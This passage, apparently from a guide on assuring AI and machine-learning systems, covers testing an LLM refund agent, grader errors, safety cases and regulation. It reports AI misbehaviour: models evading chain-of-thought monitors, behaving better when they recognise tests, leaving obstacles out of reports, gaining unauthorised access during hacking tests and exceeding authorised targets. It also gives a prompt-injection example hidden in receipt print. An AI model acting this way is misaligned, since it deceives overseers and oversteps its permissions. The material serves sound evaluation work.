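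With the permissions settled, the shop can see which unacceptable outcomes still depend on the model:

| Unacceptable outcome | Main control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refund over $100, or a second refund on one order | Code check | Code review and conventional tests |
| Disclosure of another customer's order | Access only to the signed-in customer's records | Tests of access rights |
| Refund that the policy forbids | The model's judgement | Graded conversations |
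| Refusal of a refund that the shop owes | The model's judgement, appeal to staff | Graded conversations |
| Message that confirms a refund nobody paid | Comparison with the payment record | Tests with a failing payment system |

Testers should run the whole agent, with its prompt, tools and code check, on a copy of the shop's database. Last month's conversations are a good source of test cases, but the shop can't simply replay them, because a customer's recorded reply won't fit if the agent asks for a photograph where an employee asked for a receipt. A person or a second language model has to play the customer, and should be as vague as real customers and, like them, occasionally dishonest.

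The tasks also have to come from the intended use. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with over 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The results are good evidence of how the model handles coding at OpenAI, but they provide very little evidence of how it would handle refunds.

Before the test, two employees should decide each case separately. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the shop cannot sensibly require the agent to be right 99% of the time. It can rewrite its policy to settle the common disputes and send the rest to a person.

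If 299 randomly chosen conversations produce no forbidden refund, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ordinary requests lead to one. That still allows up to ten forbidden refunds a day, worth up to $1,000, which the owners can compare with what they would pay people to do the work.

The 1% figure doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random. Testers have to attack every channel through which text reaches the model. An attacker might use prompt injection, such as uploading a receipt with a line of tiny print claiming that every customer now gets the maximum refund. A customer might also buy three $100 items as separate orders to stay under the limit. A list of the attacks that succeeded and what the shop did about each is more useful than a success rate, which would mostly reflect how inventive the testers were.

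The shop should repeat the tests when it edits the prompt, adds a tool or moves to a new model. The shop can also run 50 fixed cases every night in case the supplier changes the model without notice. If a change makes the agent fail 5% of such cases, one night's run has a 92% chance of showing at least one failure.

### Errors in automated grading

Nobody wants to read 50 conversations every morning, so teams often have another language model grade them. Suppose the grader reads 1,000 conversations, of which 20 contain a forbidden refund. It catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 3% of the others:

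```
bad conversations caught   = 80% of 20   = 16
good conversations flagged = 3% of 980   ≈ 29
reported failure rate      = 45 / 1,000  = 4.5%
true failure rate          = 20 / 1,000  = 2%
```

The shop can correct the 4.5% if it knows the grader's error rates, but a small error in those rates can change the result a lot. If the grader wrongly flags 4% of good conversations instead of 3%, the same 45 flags imply a true failure rate of only about 0.7%. Distinguishing 3% from 4% takes thousands of conversations that people have also graded. With only 200 good conversations, six false alarms are consistent with any rate from about 1% to 6%.

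It takes less work for people to read all 45 flagged conversations and a random 200 of the other 955. If they find 16 real failures among the flagged conversations and none in the sample, the shop can be 95% confident that the other 955 contain at most 12 more.

Graders can also reward the wrong thing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason for the shop's grader to check the payment records instead of relying on the agent's own account.

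Like graders, automated searches of old transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An AI-driven search first identified about 141,000 transcripts of tests with possible internet access, and a scan of those found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

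Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four known cases is reassuring but weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

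### Models that recognise tests

A detector can't tell a test image from a real one in any way that matters, but a language model may notice that a customer called Test User has ordered exactly one kettle. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be too good. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it takes to be real:

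```
failure rate in tests = 10% × 5% = 0.5%
failure rate in use              = 5%
```

Running more of the same tests would only measure the 0.5% more precisely.

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised the same problem as its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that test awareness might weaken the report's assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

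A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In the four hacking incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Testers therefore have to verify that a test environment is closed.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, with names and addresses replaced, and by giving simulated customers a plausible order history. It can then ask the model, in a separate run, which conversations look like tests. If the model labels test conversations as tests no more often than real ones, that is some evidence that the tests are realistic, though a model might recognise a test without reporting it. The best check is to compare the failure rate in tests with the rate among audited conversations from a small live trial.

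### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026, and reported their risks and test results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the highlights that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers.

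These findings make the unchanged alignment scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz concludes that if a new model recognises more tests than the old one, it may behave worse in use despite an equal score. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

Both models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a cheerful message to the customer that doesn't mention that the payment system failed. OpenAI adds that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but a company that uses the same model in its own product, with its own prompt, doesn't automatically get that benefit.

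OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than earlier models, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse. A deployer who assumed that the new models were at least as safe as the earlier ones would have skipped the tests needed to find this weakness.

After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified how the test related to the model's training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Astra's result is a real improvement, but the model may still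 respond badly to a different kind of temptation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, of which these carry most of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
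- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker findings, from earlier models, from deliberately adversarial training, from the way it trained these models and from its alignment tests. Weak evidence can add up to a strong case if the findings are independent. If four independent findings each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. A model's ability to recognise tests could undermine more than one of Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. The report also includes a review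 by Claude, which is hardly independent.

In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also had other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff.

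Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long plan without someone noticing is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. This reasoning is sound for the models of July 2026, but it will stop holding as models improve.

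They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The two conclusions are compatible, just as an inspector may judge that an old car is unlikely to kill anyone because it can't exceed 30 km/h and still have no confidence in its brakes.

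### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. But if a company can veto a review, readers will never learn of the reviews it stopped. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out newer terms:

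| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic, new terms | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

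METR's access at Anthropic looks stronger, because an evaluator with an agreed scope may never see a problem just outside it. OpenAI has spread the work across four organisations, so a mistake or conflict of interest at one of them matters less. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime.

Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. With access to extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

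Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, by its own account has strong social ties to such people, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right about authority, but the charge that METR is too close to be critical is weaker, given what it has published. Besides the two reviews of the August report, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

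### Teams of agents

The shop might add two agents to work with the refund agent, one that looks for fraud and another that writes to customers, and test each separately. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that teams can act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

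Testing agents separately could greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent and the fraud agent each check the order history in 98% of cases when working alone, but in only 80% when the other is present. If their lapses are independent, both would skip the check in 0.04% of cases at the first rate and 4% at the second, which is 100 times as often.

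The shop could make the fraud agent explicitly responsible for the order history, but it would still have to test the three agents together and retest them whenever it changes one of them or how they divide the work.

### Proposals for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case for a language model or agent can contain, and offer reusable patterns for common problems. In one pattern, for systems whose right answers nobody can establish, the developer argues that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Another pattern handles updates by linking claims to live measurements, so that the case changes with the system. Lee and colleagues apply the approach to a government tool that evaluates tenders.

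Average error rates are not enough to show whether an agent is safer than employees at handling refunds. Even if the agent wrongly grants 2% of requests and employees 3%, the same trick can work on every copy of the agent in one afternoon, whereas employees make different mistakes from one another.

Developers can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm, as METR largely did. Lee and colleagues cite a published template for showing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. This argument no longer works for the newest models. OpenAI has determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, so a safety case for them has to rely on safeguards and alignment, for which the evidence is weaker.

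Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) make a more specific proposal for cars that take spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* provides one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Having both is useful because a car that refused every instruction would pass any test that checked only whether it rejected dangerous ones. They try the proposal on SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, using nine situations such as changing lanes and reversing.

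But nine situations can't cover open-ended language. The instruction "reverse" is safe on an empty driveway but deadly if a child is behind the car. Yu and colleagues also justify accepting safe instructions partly as a way to avoid penalty points, which affect the simulator's score but don't matter to a passenger.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to plans for outside groups to verify safety cases. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. Lee and colleagues' templates could help standardise the form of the claims, but they don't provide the missing methods of measurement.

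Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can develop standards without relying on private judgement. METR's October review supports this, because the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring were missing from the public report. A reader of that version would have thought the monitoring better than METR did.

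## Making the assurance case and deciding on release

By the time the carmaker decides whether to release the stop-sign detector, different teams have produced data audits, test results, timing measurements and perhaps some proofs. An assurance case, such as a safety case, connects this evidence in a single argument.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most 1 in 5,000 stop signs in its ODD |
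| Evidence | A test on 14,978 signs without a miss |
| Argument | A detector with a higher miss rate would pass this test at most 5% of the time |
| Assumption | The test signs are typical of those the car will meet |
| Counter-evidence | Track recordings in which the detector missed two signs in low sun |

Safety engineers call any reason to doubt a case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt it. The recordings in low sun rebut the claim, so the carmaker has to improve the detector or claim less. If all the test signs stood in one county, that would undercut the claim. The detector might still be good enough, but the carmaker would need more evidence to show it.

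### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for ML components, builds the assurance case in stages, and in each stage engineers fill in a template for part of the argument.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the car and its roads |
| 2. Requirements | The ML requirements capture those safety requirements | Expert review, simulation |
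| 3. Data | The data is good enough for training and testing | Data requirements, checks against them, a log of decisions |
| 4. Learning | The team developed and chose the model soundly | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each ML requirement on new data | Independent tests, formal proofs or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the car | Integration tests, a log of expected errors and the car's response to them |

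The stages are iterative, so if the model fails in fog at stage 5, the team may have to collect more data or renegotiate the requirement. Hawkins and colleagues base the main argument on verification and use stages 3 and 4 to add confidence to it, because good data and careful development don't show that a model meets its requirements.

AMLAS covers only the ML component. It assumes that the car's hazard analysis produced the right safety requirements, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. Hawkins and colleagues also leave some claims for others to develop, including that the test computer represents the one in the car and that a formal model represents the real network. A team that fills in every template therefore still has to address rounding and compiler faults, which can mean that a proof doesn't hold for the deployed implementation.

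### The stop-sign detector's case

Hawkins presents the detector's argument in five fragments, which cover a single pass through development and end at verification. Put together, with AMLAS's deployment stage added as the last branch, they look like this:

```
G1  The detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD
    Assumption: the hazard analysis set the right requirements
    Assumption: other teams have dealt with hardware and platform faults

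    G2  The ML requirements capture the safety requirements
        Evidence: reasons for choosing an mAP of 0.90

    G3  The data is good enough
        Evidence: a check on each of the five data requirements

    G4  The team developed and chose the model soundly
        Evidence: development log, internal tests

    G5  The model meets the ML requirements on independent data
        Evidence: verification images, haze test

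    G6  The detector still meets its safety requirements in the car
        Evidence: none yet
```

Every branch has at least one serious defeater:

| Branch | Defeater | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | A detector can meet every requirement and still miss the same signs in every frame | A limit on missed signs instead of missed frames |
| G3 | German roads and synthetic rain stand in for British roads and real rain | Tests on British images and real heavy rain |
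| G4 | The starting weights came from a truck whose training images nobody has checked | Records of those images, or training from random weights |
| G5 | The haze result covers only fairly thin fog and may belong to another network | Tests of this detector in measured fog |
| G6 | Nobody has shown that the compiled detector works in the car | Timing, comparison and whole-car tests |

G2 is the weakest part of the case because more evidence in the other branches can't fix it. If the requirements allow a dangerous detector, that detector will pass even a perfect test against them. G6 is the next weakest. It has no evidence, but the team knows how to collect it.

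### Testing the case with a bad detector

A useful test of an assurance case is whether it would reject a detector known to be bad. For example, a detector that always misses the same 5% of stop signs and always finds the rest meets the 95% requirement. It also passes all the other requirements if it places signs accurately, raises no false alarms and performs equally well in every kind of weather.

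This detector would therefore pass under the published argument, but even with the stored map as a backup, the car would drive through stop signs 250 times as often as the illustrative limit of one in 50,000 allows.

Validating the requirements in simulation, as AMLAS suggests, could have caught the problem. But AMLAS also allows expert review for this step, so a team could follow the method and skip the simulation.

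### A sample decision

The carmaker can release the detector, release it with limits, or refuse to release it. Based on the published evidence, it should refuse to release the detector for driverless use across the full operational design domain (ODD), because no test establishes an upper limit on how often the detector misses a sign entirely.

A limited release needs much less evidence. Suppose the cars drive only on routes where staff have recently compared the stored map with the road, and always stop at signs on the map. The detector then matters only for signs missing from the map, such as temporary ones:

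```
signs missing from the map      = 1 in 500
detector misses among those     = 1 in 100
signs that both miss            = 1/500 × 1/100
                                = 1 in 50,000
```

If staff check 1,497 randomly chosen signs and find all of them on the map, they can claim the first figure with 95% confidence. If the detector then finds all of 299 signs that are not on the map, the team can claim the second with the same confidence. The team doesn't have to assume that the map and the detector fail independently, because it tests the detector on signs that the map lacks. If the combined rate were above the limit, at least one of the two figures would be wrong, so the chance of passing both tests would be at most 5%.

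The written decision might read:

> The safety board refuses driverless release across the full ODD. It will approve 50 cars for surveyed routes in dry daylight with visibility above 1,000 metres, once the map survey, the test on 299 unmapped signs and the whole-car tests have passed on the deployed version. A safety driver will stay in each car until the fleet has encountered 50,000 stop signs. Any change to the weights, compiler, camera or routes ends this approval.

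### Confirmation bias and false precision

Critics object that an assurance case encourages its writers to look for support and overlook problems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the work aims to build a case for the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds overconfidence and groupthink, and warns that developers may try to demonstrate that their system is safe instead of impartially assessing whether it is. For example, an engineer who hopes for approval may be satisfied that the detector withstands a haze setting of 0.5 and not work out, as someone looking for a flaw would, that this is fairly thin fog.

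Another objection concerns numbers. Suppose an assessor is "95% confident" in each of six claims and multiplies the figures as if they were independent:

```
six claims at 95%      = 0.95^6 = 74%
six claims at 99%      = 0.99^6 = 94%
merged into three, 95% = 0.95^3 = 86%
```

Few people could say what evidence separates 95% from 99% confidence in a data audit, yet the choice changes the result by 20 points. Merging the claims in pairs raises the result by 12 points without any new evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour. A 95% figure from a test on randomly chosen signs, however, has a definite statistical meaning. The carmaker should use percentages only for such results and describe its other doubts in words.

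The usual way to counter bias is to have independent reviewers challenge the work, which US bank guidance also expects for important models. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why this is useful, because the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* calls competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually arrive near the end. By then, correcting a requirement for the stop-sign detector could mean collecting new images and retraining.

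*Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and recording them in the case, much as safety engineers log hazards. It also describes a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. The carmaker could ask one engineer to argue that the car will drive through more than one stop sign in 50,000, perhaps starting with the bad detector described above.

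Lists of common fallacies can help people find flaws in an assurance case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of a drone described as safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the zero-failure rule, 100 good flights show only that fewer than about 3% of flights go wrong.

Teams also have to write down why they dismissed a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the assumptions too, since the team should reconsider the defeater if those assumptions change. For the detector, the team might record that it accepted images from a different camera because the resolution was the same, and that it will reconsider if anyone moves the camera on the car.

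A log contains only the doubts that somebody thought of. One way to estimate the rest is capture-recapture, a method that Borg and colleagues used when they inspected documents for SMIRK, their simulated emergency braking system. Suppose two people review a case separately. One finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same:

```
estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10      = 30
found so far    = 20 + 15 − 10      = 25
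probably left   = 30 − 25           = 5
```

The estimate assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to miss the hard problems, so the true number left is probably higher than estimated.

### How SMIRK's case compares

SMIRK's safety case is more complete than the stop-sign example. Borg and colleagues went through all six stages of AMLAS and published the 34 documents, data sets and other items that the method calls for, along with the code. They included the deployment stage, which Hawkins leaves out, but they deployed SMIRK only in a simulator.

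| | Stop-sign detector | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS stages covered | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Images | Real German roads, some synthetic weather | Entirely simulated |
| Review of requirements | A justification of the mAP threshold still needed | Formal inspection by people from the partner organisations |
| Whole-vehicle tests | None | 38 scenarios, each repeated with small random changes |
| Known errors | Left for further iterations | A published log |

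Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values appeared at least once. They then repeated all the scenarios with distances, speeds and other numbers shifted by up to 10%.

The simulator limits what these tests can show. Only scripted objects appear on its roads, so SMIRK was never tested on whether it would ignore a postbox or a cyclist. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

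The case also shows how counter-evidence can be recorded without affecting the conclusion. In the independent test, SMIRK with its monitor detected 94% of pedestrians within 80 metres, above the required 93%, but only 78% of those partly hidden. Borg and colleagues logged the weaker performance on hidden pedestrians as an expected result and concluded that the system met all its requirements. The formal inspections also left the mismatch between the written 1% limit and the 3% in the results uncorrected. Three of the developers themselves decided that the final requirements-based tests had passed.

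Outsiders can find these problems only because the case is public, a strength few commercial cases share. The problems also show that following every stage of AMLAS doesn't guarantee a sound argument.

### Approval in aviation

A good assurance case doesn't by itself give anyone permission to sell a product. In European aviation that permission depends on EASA, which is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to the EU's AI Act.

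EASA's proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Applicants can use the first proposal to prepare, but it has no legal force.

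EASA classifies AI systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, but not Level 3. In Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, released in June, EASA (2026) explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. The paper is draft guidance, and comments closed on 12 August.

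In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, whether the human role is realistic, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. EASA also suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. By that reasoning, a program that labels training images would need much more scrutiny if nobody checked its labels.

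The industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 is still unpublished. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. In August 2025, EUROCAE and SAE International hoped to publish it in June 2026 but were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot.

The August 2025 draft standard covers only supervised models that do not learn in use, up to assurance Level C. Developers therefore can't use it for a network whose hazard assessment calls for Level A or B, such as one whose failure could cause a crash. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans separate reports on both, and a gap analysis on reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

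### ISO/PAS 8800 and the firms that use it

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full international standard. According to ISO (2024), ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. This lack of detail makes Hawkins's worked example useful, but it also leaves many choices in that example, including the mAP threshold, to the developer.

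ISO already lists its specification ISO PAS 8800 for revision. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records a project that began in June 2026 to write a technical report on applying the specification.

SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) announced that Geely, a Chinese carmaker, was the first to have its AI safety process certified. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of Dongfeng's development centre in August. Both certificates cover company processes, so neither shows that a particular detector finds stop signs. The announcements come from the certifiers, who sell the service, and experts from SGS's automotive arm helped write the specification.

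A product certificate is closer to what a car buyer would want. In May, Cox (2026) reported in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* that the chip-design company Synopsys had obtained the first one. A carmaker that buys a certified part would still need evidence about its own camera and braking software, and about the roads its cars will use.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 practitioners and researchers for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), then six in a second round. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies had no formal process for following it. Interviewees described shortcuts and false claims of compliance with the older standard ISO 26262. One argued that a company can't write a safety case for each of thousands of software updates. Several distinguished between complying with a standard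 and making a car safe.

The sample was small and two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden, so it provides little information about Chinese carmakers such as Geely. It does suggest that a carmaker should collect evidence automatically as it builds each version. Engineers who assemble the case after the work is finished will be under pressure to justify what they have already built.

### The EU AI Act

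The AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act requires these systems to have:

- a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life
- suitable and well-governed data for training and testing
- technical documentation and automatic logs
- instructions that let deployers understand the system's limits
- effective human oversight
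- appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as scoring people for loans, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

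The Act amends the safety laws for cars and aircraft so that future rules must take these duties into account, rather than imposing the duties directly. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal in response. The car with the stop-sign detector drives on UK roads, so the Act would matter only if the carmaker also sold the car in the EU.

| Document | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
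|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments closed, further proposal to follow |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published industry specification | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it |
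| AMLAS | Research guidance | Published in 2021, voluntary |

### A release checklist

The checklist below is for the limited release in the sample decision. Each row names one person who can refuse approval, and none of them should report to the manager responsible for the launch date. If 50 cars each meet 100 stop signs a day, the fleet will meet 50,000 signs in ten days. At the permitted rate, it would miss one sign on average, and the chance of missing four or more would be only about 2%.

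| Item | Evidence | Decision-maker | Remaining risk | Withdraw approval if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hazard analysis, simulation of the worst detector they allow | Vehicle safety lead | A hazard nobody thought of | An incident reveals a new hazard |
| Data | Label audit, leakage check, source records | Data quality lead | A hidden trigger in the images | A supplier reports tampering |
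| Map | 1,497 signs checked, none missing | Mapping lead | Signs put up since the survey | A new survey shows more than 1 in 500 missing |
| Detector | 299 unmapped signs found without a miss | Independent test lead | Rare signs and unusual light | Logs show more than 1 in 100 unmapped signs missed |
| Deployed version | Comparison with the trained model, latency of every frame | Platform lead | A compiler bug that no test triggered | Anyone changes the weights, compiler or hardware |
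| Fallback | Braking tests on a track, a rehearsed rollback | Operations lead | A road more slippery than in the tests | A monitor or the reserve controller fails |
| Whole case | Independent review, log of open and dismissed defeaters | Chair of the safety board | Every doubt still open, listed above the signature | The cars miss four stop signs in the first 50,000, or a key assumption proves false |
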